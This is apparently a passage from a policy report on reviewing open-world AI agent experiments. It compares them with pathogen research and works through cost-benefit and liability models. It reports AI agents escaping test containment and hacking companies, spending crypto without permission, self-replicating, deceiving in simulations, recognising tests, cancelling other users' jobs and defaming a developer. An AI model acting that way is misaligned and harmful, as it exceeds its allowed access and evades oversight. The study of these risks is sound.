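Agents start to resemble an outbreak at Level 3. According to Qu and colleagues, the agents persist if they create working copies faster than other people take them down. A group that starts ten copies a day will die out if companies close twelve a day, but will keep growing if they close only eight.

Companies have much more control over this race than doctors have over flu. When an agent that runs on a commercial model copies itself, it copies only files and instructions. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can cut off every copy whose account it recognises. This protection disappears if the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The agent can then copy the model too if it finds a computer powerful enough to run it.

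#### How close agents are to supporting themselves

There is little evidence on whether AI agents can earn enough to pay for themselves. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings could just about pay for that model. But the blogging agent is one anecdote, and Sage's agents raised very little in their second fundraiser even with a team looking after them. In a test of freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent, though that result dates from 2025 and current models are far stronger.

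An agent may also take money that isn't its own. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal OpenAI model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing an app. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value, so the incident is not evidence that an agent could take enough to pay its own running costs.

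There is more evidence about copying. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites experiments in which models created a separate, running copy of themselves on the same machine. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, June 2026) describes an AI worm that researchers built to spread between devices without human guidance, though not every expert was alarmed by it. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was warning that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap, badly secured devices.

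Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat of AI worms less new than it seems. Ordinary computer worms have spread between badly secured machines since the 1980s, and security teams have a lot of practice stopping them. The main difference is that an AI worm can make decisions that used to require a human hacker. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote that agents had already broken into systems and out of their test environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical.

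The third premise is false for nearly all open-world experiments so far, because the operators could shut their agents down. It would be much closer to true if agents could copy their own model, hold money and rent servers. A reviewer can ask about each of these abilities before the experiment starts.

#### What remains after a shutdown

Shutting down an agent does not undo what it has done. Sage could tell its agents to stop emailing strangers, but it could not retrieve the messages they had already sent, and a charity worker who believed the false claim about Heifer may still believe it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash passed the link to its altered rules to another agent, so closing Ash's account would not have removed the link from the other agent's messages. These effects can be unpleasant for the people affected, but they usually stay about the same size or fade, whereas a disease outbreak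 grows.

### Whether containment protects outsiders

Pathogen research endangers the public mainly if a pathogen leaves the laboratory through accident or theft. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists escape from containment among the main objections to this work.

In an open-world experiment, the researcher deliberately lets the agents interact with outsiders, because that contact is part of what the researcher wants to study. No barrier separates the agents from outsiders, so the fourth premise is false almost by definition. Outsiders depend for protection on limits within the experiment, such as a spending cap, a person who approves messages, and an operator who notices trouble quickly enough to stop it.

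The premise does fit sealed experiments, some of which failed to contain their agents in 2026. OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that should have been offline. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, but those agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

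Like the anthrax and smallpox lapses of 2014, these incidents happened at organisations that should have been among the best at preventing them. Experts disagree about what went wrong. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people told these systems to hack and they did, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried by the agents themselves, because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies with strong financial reasons to prevent it.

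Mitchell and Hobbhahn could both be right, and both views support an outside check on the containment. Mitchell's view implies that someone should review the designers' choices before the test begins, and if Hobbhahn is right, the designers can't count on the agents to stay inside a weak barrier.

The 2026 record doesn't show that open experiments are riskier than sealed ones. Sealed tests led to break-ins at real companies, while the AI Village and *Agents of Chaos*, which knowingly exposed outsiders, mostly caused nuisance. The sealed tests gave hacking tasks to very capable models with reduced safeguards, so AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is not a sound estimate of the accident rate for ordinary experiments. Still, a rule that applied only to open-world experiments would have missed the most serious incidents of the year.

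### A closer comparison: releasing modified organisms

Biologists also release modified organisms outdoors on purpose, which resembles an open-world experiment more closely than a ferret study does. One of the first disputes over such a release involved bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Many crops can survive temperatures slightly below freezing if no ice forms on them, but *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves, makes a protein that starts ice crystals. In the early 1980s, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein and proposed spraying the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants, where they might crowd out the natural kind.

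NIH approved the trial in 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, then sued with the Foundation on Economic Trends and other groups, and a federal judge blocked the trial in May 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court agreed that the trial could not go ahead until NIH had done a proper environmental assessment, because the agency had barely considered where the bacteria might spread. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and it lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving similar experiments.

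Meanwhile, Advanced Genetic Sciences obtained a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency for its own trial. The agency suspended the permit and fined the company in 1986, after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof. The company sprayed a strawberry field in April 1987, and Lindow's team began its potato trial a few days later. Vandals damaged both sites. Monitoring found very little spread beyond the plots.

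The parallels with agents are fairly close. The scientists wanted the bacteria to leave the laboratory, and natural strains without the ice protein already existed, much as similar agents are already on sale. NIH's mistake also resembles Sage's failure to consider beforehand who would receive its agents' emails.

The case also shows how long review can delay an experiment. Almost four years passed between NIH's approval and the first spraying, and the trials found nothing alarming. This doesn't prove that the assessment was unnecessary, since nobody had data from an outdoor trial when the court ruled. But four years is a long delay for a trial on a potato field, and an AI model would be obsolete well before a delay of that length ended.

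The comparison is weaker when it comes to consulting the people affected. Officials in Monterey County, where the company first planned its field trial, were able to object on behalf of the people living near the site. The people an agent might email live all over the world, and often nobody knows who they are until the agent picks them.

#### Testing in stages

Gene drives raise the problem of release in a more serious form. A gene drive passes an altered gene to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so the gene can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to support releasing such animals, and recommended testing in phases. Researchers would start in the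 laboratory, move to confined field trials, and then release the animals in stages, followed by long-term monitoring. They would begin each new phase only if the results of the previous one justified it.

An open-world experiment could follow the same path. The agents could start with dummy inboxes and imitation websites, then deal with volunteers on a private server. The operator could then let a few onto the live internet, with low spending limits and a person approving each message to a stranger. If the logs looked good, the operator could loosen the limits. Sage has used most of these controls, but it began approving messages only after people had complained.

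Staged testing is better suited to agents than to gene drives in one important way. A gene drive built to spread may spread beyond a small trial, so the first outdoor test could amount to a full release. If agents depend on the operator's accounts, the operator can keep the group small for as long as they want, which makes a small trial much safer.

But the results of a trial with agents go out of date faster. A mosquito strain changes little between phases, whereas Sage often adds new models, and each agent's memory changes as it works. A thousand agents may also behave differently from ten. A reviewer would have to decide which changes send an experiment back to an earlier stage. Replacing the model with a more capable one should probably do so.

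### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson from biology is to judge an experiment by what it could do and where its effects could spread, whatever its designers call it. Reviewers should therefore ask the same questions about a sealed test, a hobby project and a product launch. They should also set an expiry date for each approval. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

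Safety review of agent experiments could also usefully borrow a category of risk that the NSABB wanted assessed during the funding pause. *Gain-of-Function Research* calls it proliferation, meaning that the danger may grow as more laboratories take up the work under different safety standards. This applies even more strongly to agents because the experiments are so cheap to run. One project that sends 30 emails is hardly worth a reviewer's time, but ten thousand such projects would send 300,000, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might approve them all.

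The comparison does not justify rules as strict as those for pathogen research. Governments accept long delays and outright bans in that field because there is a small chance that an experiment will kill millions of people. No open-world agent experiment on record has posed a risk close to that, so it would be hard to justify making a team wait months for permission to let agents run an online shop.

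A general pause on agent experiments would also achieve less than the 2014 pause on pathogen research, which could stop researchers from making viruses that did not yet exist. The agents used in the experiments would still be on sale, and the people most likely to obey the pause would be researchers who publish their logs and answer complaints.

The exception is an experiment whose agents could copy their own model, pay their own running costs and keep running after the operator tried to stop them. Such agents would have most of the features that make a potential pandemic pathogen frightening, and letting reviewers refuse the experiment outright would be as reasonable as it was for the ferret studies.

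## Weighing what is learned against what is risked

A reviewer judging an open-world experiment has to compare what the researchers might learn with how the agents might harm outsiders. Decision theory can put both on one scale, but it can't supply the numbers, and most of those are still guesses for agent collectives.

### Putting a value on knowledge

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out because the person making it knew a study's result. In the notation of *Value of Information*, a paper on research design, d is a possible decision, θ stands for the facts nobody is sure of, and L(d, θ) is the loss from making that decision when those are the facts. If x is the study's result, then:

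> value of information = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_x{ min_d E[L(d, θ) | x] }

The first term is the expected loss from making the best choice now. The second is the expected loss from making the best choice after seeing the study's result, averaged over its possible results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email company has to decide whether AI agents need a person's approval before they write to strangers. Requiring approval would cost $1 million. Letting agents write freely would cost $3 million if recipients resent the messages and nothing if they don't, and the company considers the two equally likely. Without more evidence, it should require approval, because losing $1 million is better than an expected loss of $1.5 million. If it could first learn whether recipients would resent the messages, it would require approval only if they would, and its expected loss would fall to $0.5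 million. Knowing the answer is therefore worth $0.5 million, and no study of this question can be worth more.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so they are worth less than a perfect study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of one particular dataset the expected value of sample information. In this example, a sealed study with volunteers that was right 70 percent of the time would be worth $50,000, and an open study with real strangers that was right 90 percent of the time would be worth $350,000. Only the $300,000 difference supports involving strangers, because the company could get the first $50,000 of value from volunteers.

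A study that was right only 65 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the company would require approval whatever the study found. Even if it found that recipients didn't mind, there would still be a 35 percent chance of losing $3 million. That is an expected loss of $1.05 million, which is worse than paying $1 million.

#### Results that change no decision

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) similarly criticized the ferret studies in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations, and some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had still not appeared.

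Officials did act on some of the findings. The CDC sent teams to Cambodia after H5N1 samples there showed mutations known from ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, acknowledge this but point out that nobody knows whether viruses with those mutations were more dangerous than others. If they weren't, the CDC may have sent its teams to the wrong place. A study can make decisions worse if people trust it too much.

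Asking which decision a study would inform also makes it harder for researchers to rule out safer methods by defining their question narrowly, which the P3CO criterion on safer methods let them do. If the decision is whether agents need approval to email strangers, a study with volunteers is a real alternative to an open experiment, even though its research question is slightly different.

Researchers can reply that the most valuable discoveries are often unexpected. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that safer experiments could also produce unexpected benefits, so this is no reason to prefer the risky ones. Their answer is weaker for experiments on agents, because an experiment involving real strangers probably produces more surprises than a simulation whose designers wrote every part.

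#### Subtracting the expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all the outcomes:

> expected harm = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

A reviewer can then compare an open experiment with the best sealed alternative:

> net value = extra value of information − extra expected harm − extra running cost

An experiment can be unfair even if its expected benefits outweigh its risks, because the researchers and companies get most of the knowledge while outsiders bear much of the harm. Lipsitch and Galvani cite the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics, which allows experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits sufficiently offset the risks and nobody can get those benefits by safer means. The second condition could rule out an open experiment whose benefits outweigh its risks, if researchers could learn nearly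 as much from a sealed one.

### What sealed studies already teach

How much an open experiment adds depends on how good the sealed alternative is, and sealed experiments on agent collectives are getting quite good. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. Both had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

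The instructions called for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95 percent of the cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, at $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

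Each arrangement was run about 30 times on each model. On Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point on Sonnet 4.6. But when teams built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on that task, at 3 points. A team's performance on one task is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

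Srinivasan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Operators can use this advice immediately, and the study did not endanger any patients.

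#### Agents that work for different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator agent that acts for every user. The teams did worse overall in every setting.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Larger teams were also less active. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

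Some of the failures had simple causes. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user's agent had a special request, such as an early dinner because of a medication schedule. In at least 94 percent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or made the booking. But that agent had the message in front of it at the time in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from checking out until they had read their messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the runs were simply repeated.

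Sealed studies can be expensive too. Running the 74 scenarios planned for release once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An open experiment with a few agents may well cost less, which could tempt a researcher with a small budget to choose the riskier method.

#### A simulated town

Researchers can run longer experiments in a small simulated world. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents could trade credits, vote on laws, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The team ran five versions with the same roles and rules. Four used a single model each, and one used a mixture of models.

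| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes; 58 proposals and 332 votes, 98 percent of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all the agents died within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little violence, but no votes and almost no coordination |
| All four models | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

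Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves and a handful in the mixed town. This suggests that an agent's neighbours affect how it behaves. However, Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each town and used cheaper models than the companies' best.

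The team could also check what the agents said against its record of every credit and vote. The law-abiding Claude town had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some. In the mixed town, software flagged 28 messages as deceptive, but the team could confirm only 12 of them. Several of the others were truthful reports of thefts and fires. Researchers studying Moltbook had no such records, so for some questions a sealed experiment is more reliable as well as safer.

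The town wasn't completely sealed, since the agents could read live news and had limited internet access. Its operators could have switched these off.

### What sealed studies miss

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up to the simulated town, points out that in a typical simulation, one party runs every agent and the software that enforces the rules. On the open internet, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may belong to companies that don't trust each other, and no one can make both follow the same rules.

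Strangers are also hard to imitate, but sealed studies can include volunteers. The experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) had 240 human participants and included groups of people and agents choosing routes together. The agents kept responding to a shared warning by avoiding the quieter road, which slowed the group down, while many of the people took that road. The experiment didn't have to deceive anyone or approach them without consent. But volunteers know they are in a study, so they can't show how a programmer will react to an unexpected email on Christmas Day.

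Money changes behavior in ways that credits may not. In the simulated town, the Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the team could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns, and no completed bribes. Agents with bank accounts might be more effective, because a human stranger might accept the offer.

Researchers can also stage attacks by having the simulated town's software send its agents phishing messages or turn one of them into a saboteur. But someone has to think of each attack in advance, whereas real criminals keep inventing new ones as long as they can make money.

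#### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently in a sealed study because they realise it is a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the other episodes. The difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the more obviously artificial tasks may also have been easier to handle safely.

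*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the bias can go either way. A model may behave well because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated that they were in a test 15 to 55 percent of the time. Simulating real use closely works better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that in such simulations, three measures of test awareness were all within 2.6 times their real-world rates, far closer than in traditional tests.

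Realism is one of the main arguments for open experiments, but it weakens as simulations improve. Live access doesn't guarantee realism either, since agents in the AI Village have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. The arguments based on contact with real strangers, money and criminals are stronger, because even a better simulation wouldn't include them.

### An invented example with 500 agents

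In an invented example, a team wants to run 500 agents for four weeks. Each agent has an email address and a small budget, can open web accounts, and pursues an open-ended goal such as building an audience.

The team estimates that the results would be worth $2 million more than those of the best sealed version. It might reach that figure by assuming a 10 percent chance that the results save online platforms from a $20 million mistake. It expects minor harm, mostly wasted time and small losses, to cost $0.2 million. A severe outcome, in which the agents exploit a flaw in common software and shut down thousands of businesses, would cost $500 million. Both versions cost the same to run. If p is the probability of the severe outcome, then:

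> net value = $2 million − $0.2 million − p × $500 million

The experiment breaks even when p × $500 million equals $1.8 million, so p is 0.36 percent, or about 1 chance in 280.

If the true probability is 0.5 percent, the severe outcome adds $2.5 million to the expected harm, and the experiment has an expected loss of $0.7 million. Suppose a $50,000 review leads the team to fix some weaknesses, which cuts the probability to 0.2 percent. The expected harm from the severe outcome falls to $1 million, and the experiment has an expected gain of $0.75 million, including the cost of the review.

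The review is therefore worth $1.45 million if the team would otherwise have gone ahead with the experiment, but only $0.75 million if it would otherwise have cancelled.

#### Changing the assumptions

These results depend heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Break-even probability | Net value without review | Net value with review |
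|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.36% | −$0.70 million | +$0.75 million |
| Severe outcome costs $50 million | 3.6% | +$1.55 million | +$1.65 million |
| Severe outcome costs $5 billion | 0.036% | −$23.2 million | −$8.25 million |
| Extra knowledge is worth $0.5 million | 0.06% | −$2.20 million | −$0.75 million |
| Review cuts the probability only to 0.4% | 0.36% | −$0.70 million | −$0.25 million |
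| Both probabilities are ten times lower | 0.36% | +$1.55 million | +$1.65 million |

The review improves the outcome in every row, but it doesn't always make the experiment worth running. If a severe outcome would cost $5 billion, the reviewer should refuse even the improved version. The reviewer should also refuse it if the extra knowledge is worth only $0.5 million. A reviewer who looks only at safety would miss this second case, because the danger is the same as in the original example.

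The table doesn't account for the possibility that the reviewer's conditions would make the experiment less informative, for example by stopping agents from opening new accounts. If this reduced the value of what is learned by $0.75 million, it would cancel the gain.

A $50,000 review of an experiment like this pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a $500 million disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The same review would cost about 50 times as much as an experiment in which one agent submits a breathing app to Apple, and there would be no disaster of that size to prevent. The size of the worst plausible outcome is therefore a better guide to which experiments need careful review than the number of agents alone.

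### How virologists' estimates diverged

The probability of a severe outcome is the least reliable number in the example. Virologists have also struggled to estimate this probability for their own experiments, even with decades of laboratory records.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk that laboratory work on transmissible flu viruses would cause a pandemic. They used infection records from American high-containment laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. In models, the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely was 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked with such a virus.

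They then estimated the deaths, assuming that the new virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's roughly 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. They gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, or an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million seems to be a slip, because their inputs give about 17 million, which fits their expected toll of 2,000.

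Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same laboratory records and concluded that in the Rotterdam laboratory, an infection that spread to someone else would happen far less than once every 33 billion years. None of the recorded infections had involved a virus, so Fouchier began with fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years and then reduced the risk for each safety measure. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step:

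| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier's factor | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 0.1 | No data support this number |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 | Many infections in the records happened despite vaccines, so this counts the protection twice |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | Someone has to notice the exposure, and the altered virus may resist the drug |
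| Infected staff give off less virus | 0.01 | Vaccines and drugs together probably reduce this only five- to eightfold |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | No data support this number, and quarantine can't help with an infection nobody notices |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 0.5 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

The first three factors reduce the chance of an infection to about 1 in 10 million per person each year. The others reduce the chance of an infection spreading to a figure between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying these probabilities, and allowing for ten people with access to the laboratory, gives Fouchier's 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of tens of millions.

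Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory should be safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take this into account. But Fouchier multiplied the factors as if the safeguards would fail independently. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, even perfect quarantine can reduce the overall risk by no more than a factor of ten. In all three of the CDC accidents that had recently made the news, staff took dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. The Rotterdam laboratory's equipment would not protect people in the building that received such a sample.

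The clean record for viruses was also less reassuring than it looked. When an event hasn't happened in n trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.15 percent a year, which is close to the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

Gryphon's assessment narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment implied that the yearly chance of an accident in American research of this kind causing a pandemic was between 0.002 and 0.1 percent, a 50-fold range.

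#### Lower risk can mean lower value

Fouchier also argued that the ferret-adapted viruses might not spread well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would reduce the benefit as well as the risk. If only a quarter of the altered viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered very high. But health officials using the results to pick out dangerous wild viruses would be wrong at least three times out of four.

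A team might tell the reviewer that its 500 agents are too limited to cause serious trouble, and tell its funders that the experiment will show how powerful agents behave in the real world. Both claims may be partly true, but the reviewer should use the same assumptions about the agents when estimating the benefit and the harm.

### Deciding when the probability is uncertain

Agent experiments have a much shorter record than flu laboratories. By the same 3/n rule, a reviewer would need more than 800 similar experiments without a severe outcome to be fairly confident that the probability of one was below the example's 0.36 percent. The models would have changed by the time anyone had run that many. Attackers make the record even less useful. An agent on the open internet may meet malicious people every day, and *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the risk of deliberate misuse is especially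 hard to estimate because nobody can predict what a malicious person will do.

#### Using a range

A reviewer can still work with a range of probabilities. Suppose experts think the chance of a severe outcome in the 500-agent experiment could be 0.02, 0.2 or 2 percent, and consider each equally likely. The experiment has an expected net gain of $1.7 million at the lowest probability and $0.8 million at the middle one, but an expected net loss of $8.2 million at the highest. The average is a loss of $1.9 million, so the reviewer should refuse the experiment, whereas a reviewer who used only the middle estimate would approve it.

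This also shows why a review can be worth paying for even if it doesn't change the experiment's design. If the reviewer could determine which of the three probabilities was right, the team could go ahead in the two safer cases and stop in the third. That knowledge would be worth about $830,000 on average. No real review could be that accurate, but a $50,000 review can be worth its cost with less accuracy.

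#### Limiting the worst outcome

Limiting how much damage agents can do is often easier than estimating how likely they are to do it. If the team could make sure no outcome would cost more than $50 million, the break-even probability would rise from 0.36 percent to 3.6 percent, and all three of the experts' estimates would then be below it.

Limits must address the harm an experiment could cause. Giving each of 500 agents $100 caps their spending at $50,000, but it doesn't limit the damage from a false rumour or a break-in. For an experiment like this one, it matters more to limit how many new contacts agents can make, which websites they can reach and which programs they can run.

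Software should enforce these limits. Akkil and colleagues distinguish between telling an agent not to do something and making the action impossible. In their town, the software prevented agents from voting anywhere but the town hall. It did not prevent arson, and some agents committed it despite repeated instructions not to. A reviewer should give little credit for a safeguard that is only an instruction in the prompt.

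#### Starting small and stopping early

The team could also test in stages, as the National Academies recommended for gene drives. A first stage of 20 agents for one week would involve 1 percent of the full experiment's exposure. If the risk were proportional to exposure, the chance of the severe outcome would fall from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent, and its expected cost from $2.5 million to $25,000.

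Some evidence suggests that early warnings exist. In the simulated towns, differences in crime were visible within the first week. But Akkil and colleagues noticed this pattern after the runs had finished, and nobody has yet shown that an operator could use it to predict how a new collective will develop. The Grok town would also have been empty before the first weekly check, so the team would have to check on its agents much more often than once a week.

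A small trial can miss problems that appear only in larger groups. Paliskara and colleagues found that participation fell sharply between teams of four and teams of sixteen, which a test of only teams of four would have missed. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents on two models chose each available service at nearly the same rate whether the researchers gave a whole group the same random number or gave each agent a different one, but the groups' results differed markedly. Going from 20 agents to 60 and then to 200 would therefore be safer than jumping straight to 500.

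The team should write its stopping rules before it starts, while it has no results to protect. For the 500-agent experiment, it might agree to stop all the agents if any of them enters an account without permission, copies itself to another computer or keeps writing to someone who has asked it to stop. The team could also stop the experiment after a set number of complaints, but this shouldn't be the only rule, because people who receive a convincing false message may not realize they have reason to complain.

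## Why review beforehand and not only penalties afterwards

The main argument for relying on liability is that experimenters who expect to pay for all the harm their agents do have good reason to take precautions, even without a reviewer. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises the opposing view of legal scholars such as Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that rules set in advance can prevent harm and not just compensate for it. But the threat of a lawsuit also prevents harm if experimenters take it seriously. Supporters of prior review therefore have to show that this threat is too weak for open-world experiments.

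*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, compares liability after harm with safety regulation beforehand. The choice depends on whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether they would be sued, whether they or the regulator know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. The answers differ for a university team, a hobbyist and a large AI company.

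### Whether the experimenter can pay

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the mathematics. Suppose someone spends x on precautions, the probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident would do harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A person who would have to pay for all of h faces exactly that sum, so they choose the right precautions without being told to. But a person with assets y can't pay more than y, and victims sue only with some probability q. That person minimises a smaller sum:

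> x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The table uses invented numbers to show what three experimenters would expect to pay after an accident, which is q × min(h, y).

| Experimenter | Assets and insurance | Chance of having to pay | Expected payment for $5 million of harm | Expected payment for $500 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team | $100 million | 80% | $4 million | $80 million |
| Hobbyist | $50,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
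| Large AI company | $50 billion | 60% | $3 million | $300 million |

The hobbyist expects to pay $10,000 even if the experiment could do a hundred times more damage, so the larger risk gives them no extra reason to be careful. Economists call people "judgment-proof" when they can't pay for the harm they cause. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), such people take too few precautions and do too much of the risky activity.

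*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that large firms can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. A catastrophe could cost more than a large firm can pay, but a company with $50 billion could pay for any harm that agent experiments are known to have caused so far. Inability to pay is therefore a strong reason to review a hobbyist's most dangerous experiments, but it is a reason to review a large company's experiments only if the worst outcome would be enormous.

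Courts could also increase the penalty. If an injurer has to pay for harm h only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the full incentive. The company in the table would then owe $833 million for $500 million of harm whenever its victims won. The increase would not affect the hobbyist, who can pay only $50,000.

### Whether anyone will sue

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word article attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator claimed not to have asked for the article or read it before publication, but left the agent running for six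 days afterwards.

The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown. Shambaugh would have to identify this person before suing, and they might have little money.

An anonymous hobbyist could ignore a review requirement as easily as the threat of liability. This is a serious problem for supporters of prior review, because the people least deterred by liability are also the least likely to contact a reviewer. The requirement could still reach hobbyists who mean well but don't know what can go wrong. Rathbun's operator apologised and claimed to have meant well, so they might have filled in a short form about what the agent was allowed to publish.

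A university team is much easier to find, especially if it publishes its logs. Publishing them also makes it easier to sue than a team that did the same harm and kept quiet. A large company is easy to find once people know its agents were responsible, but a business that suffers a break-in may be unable to tell whose agents did it.

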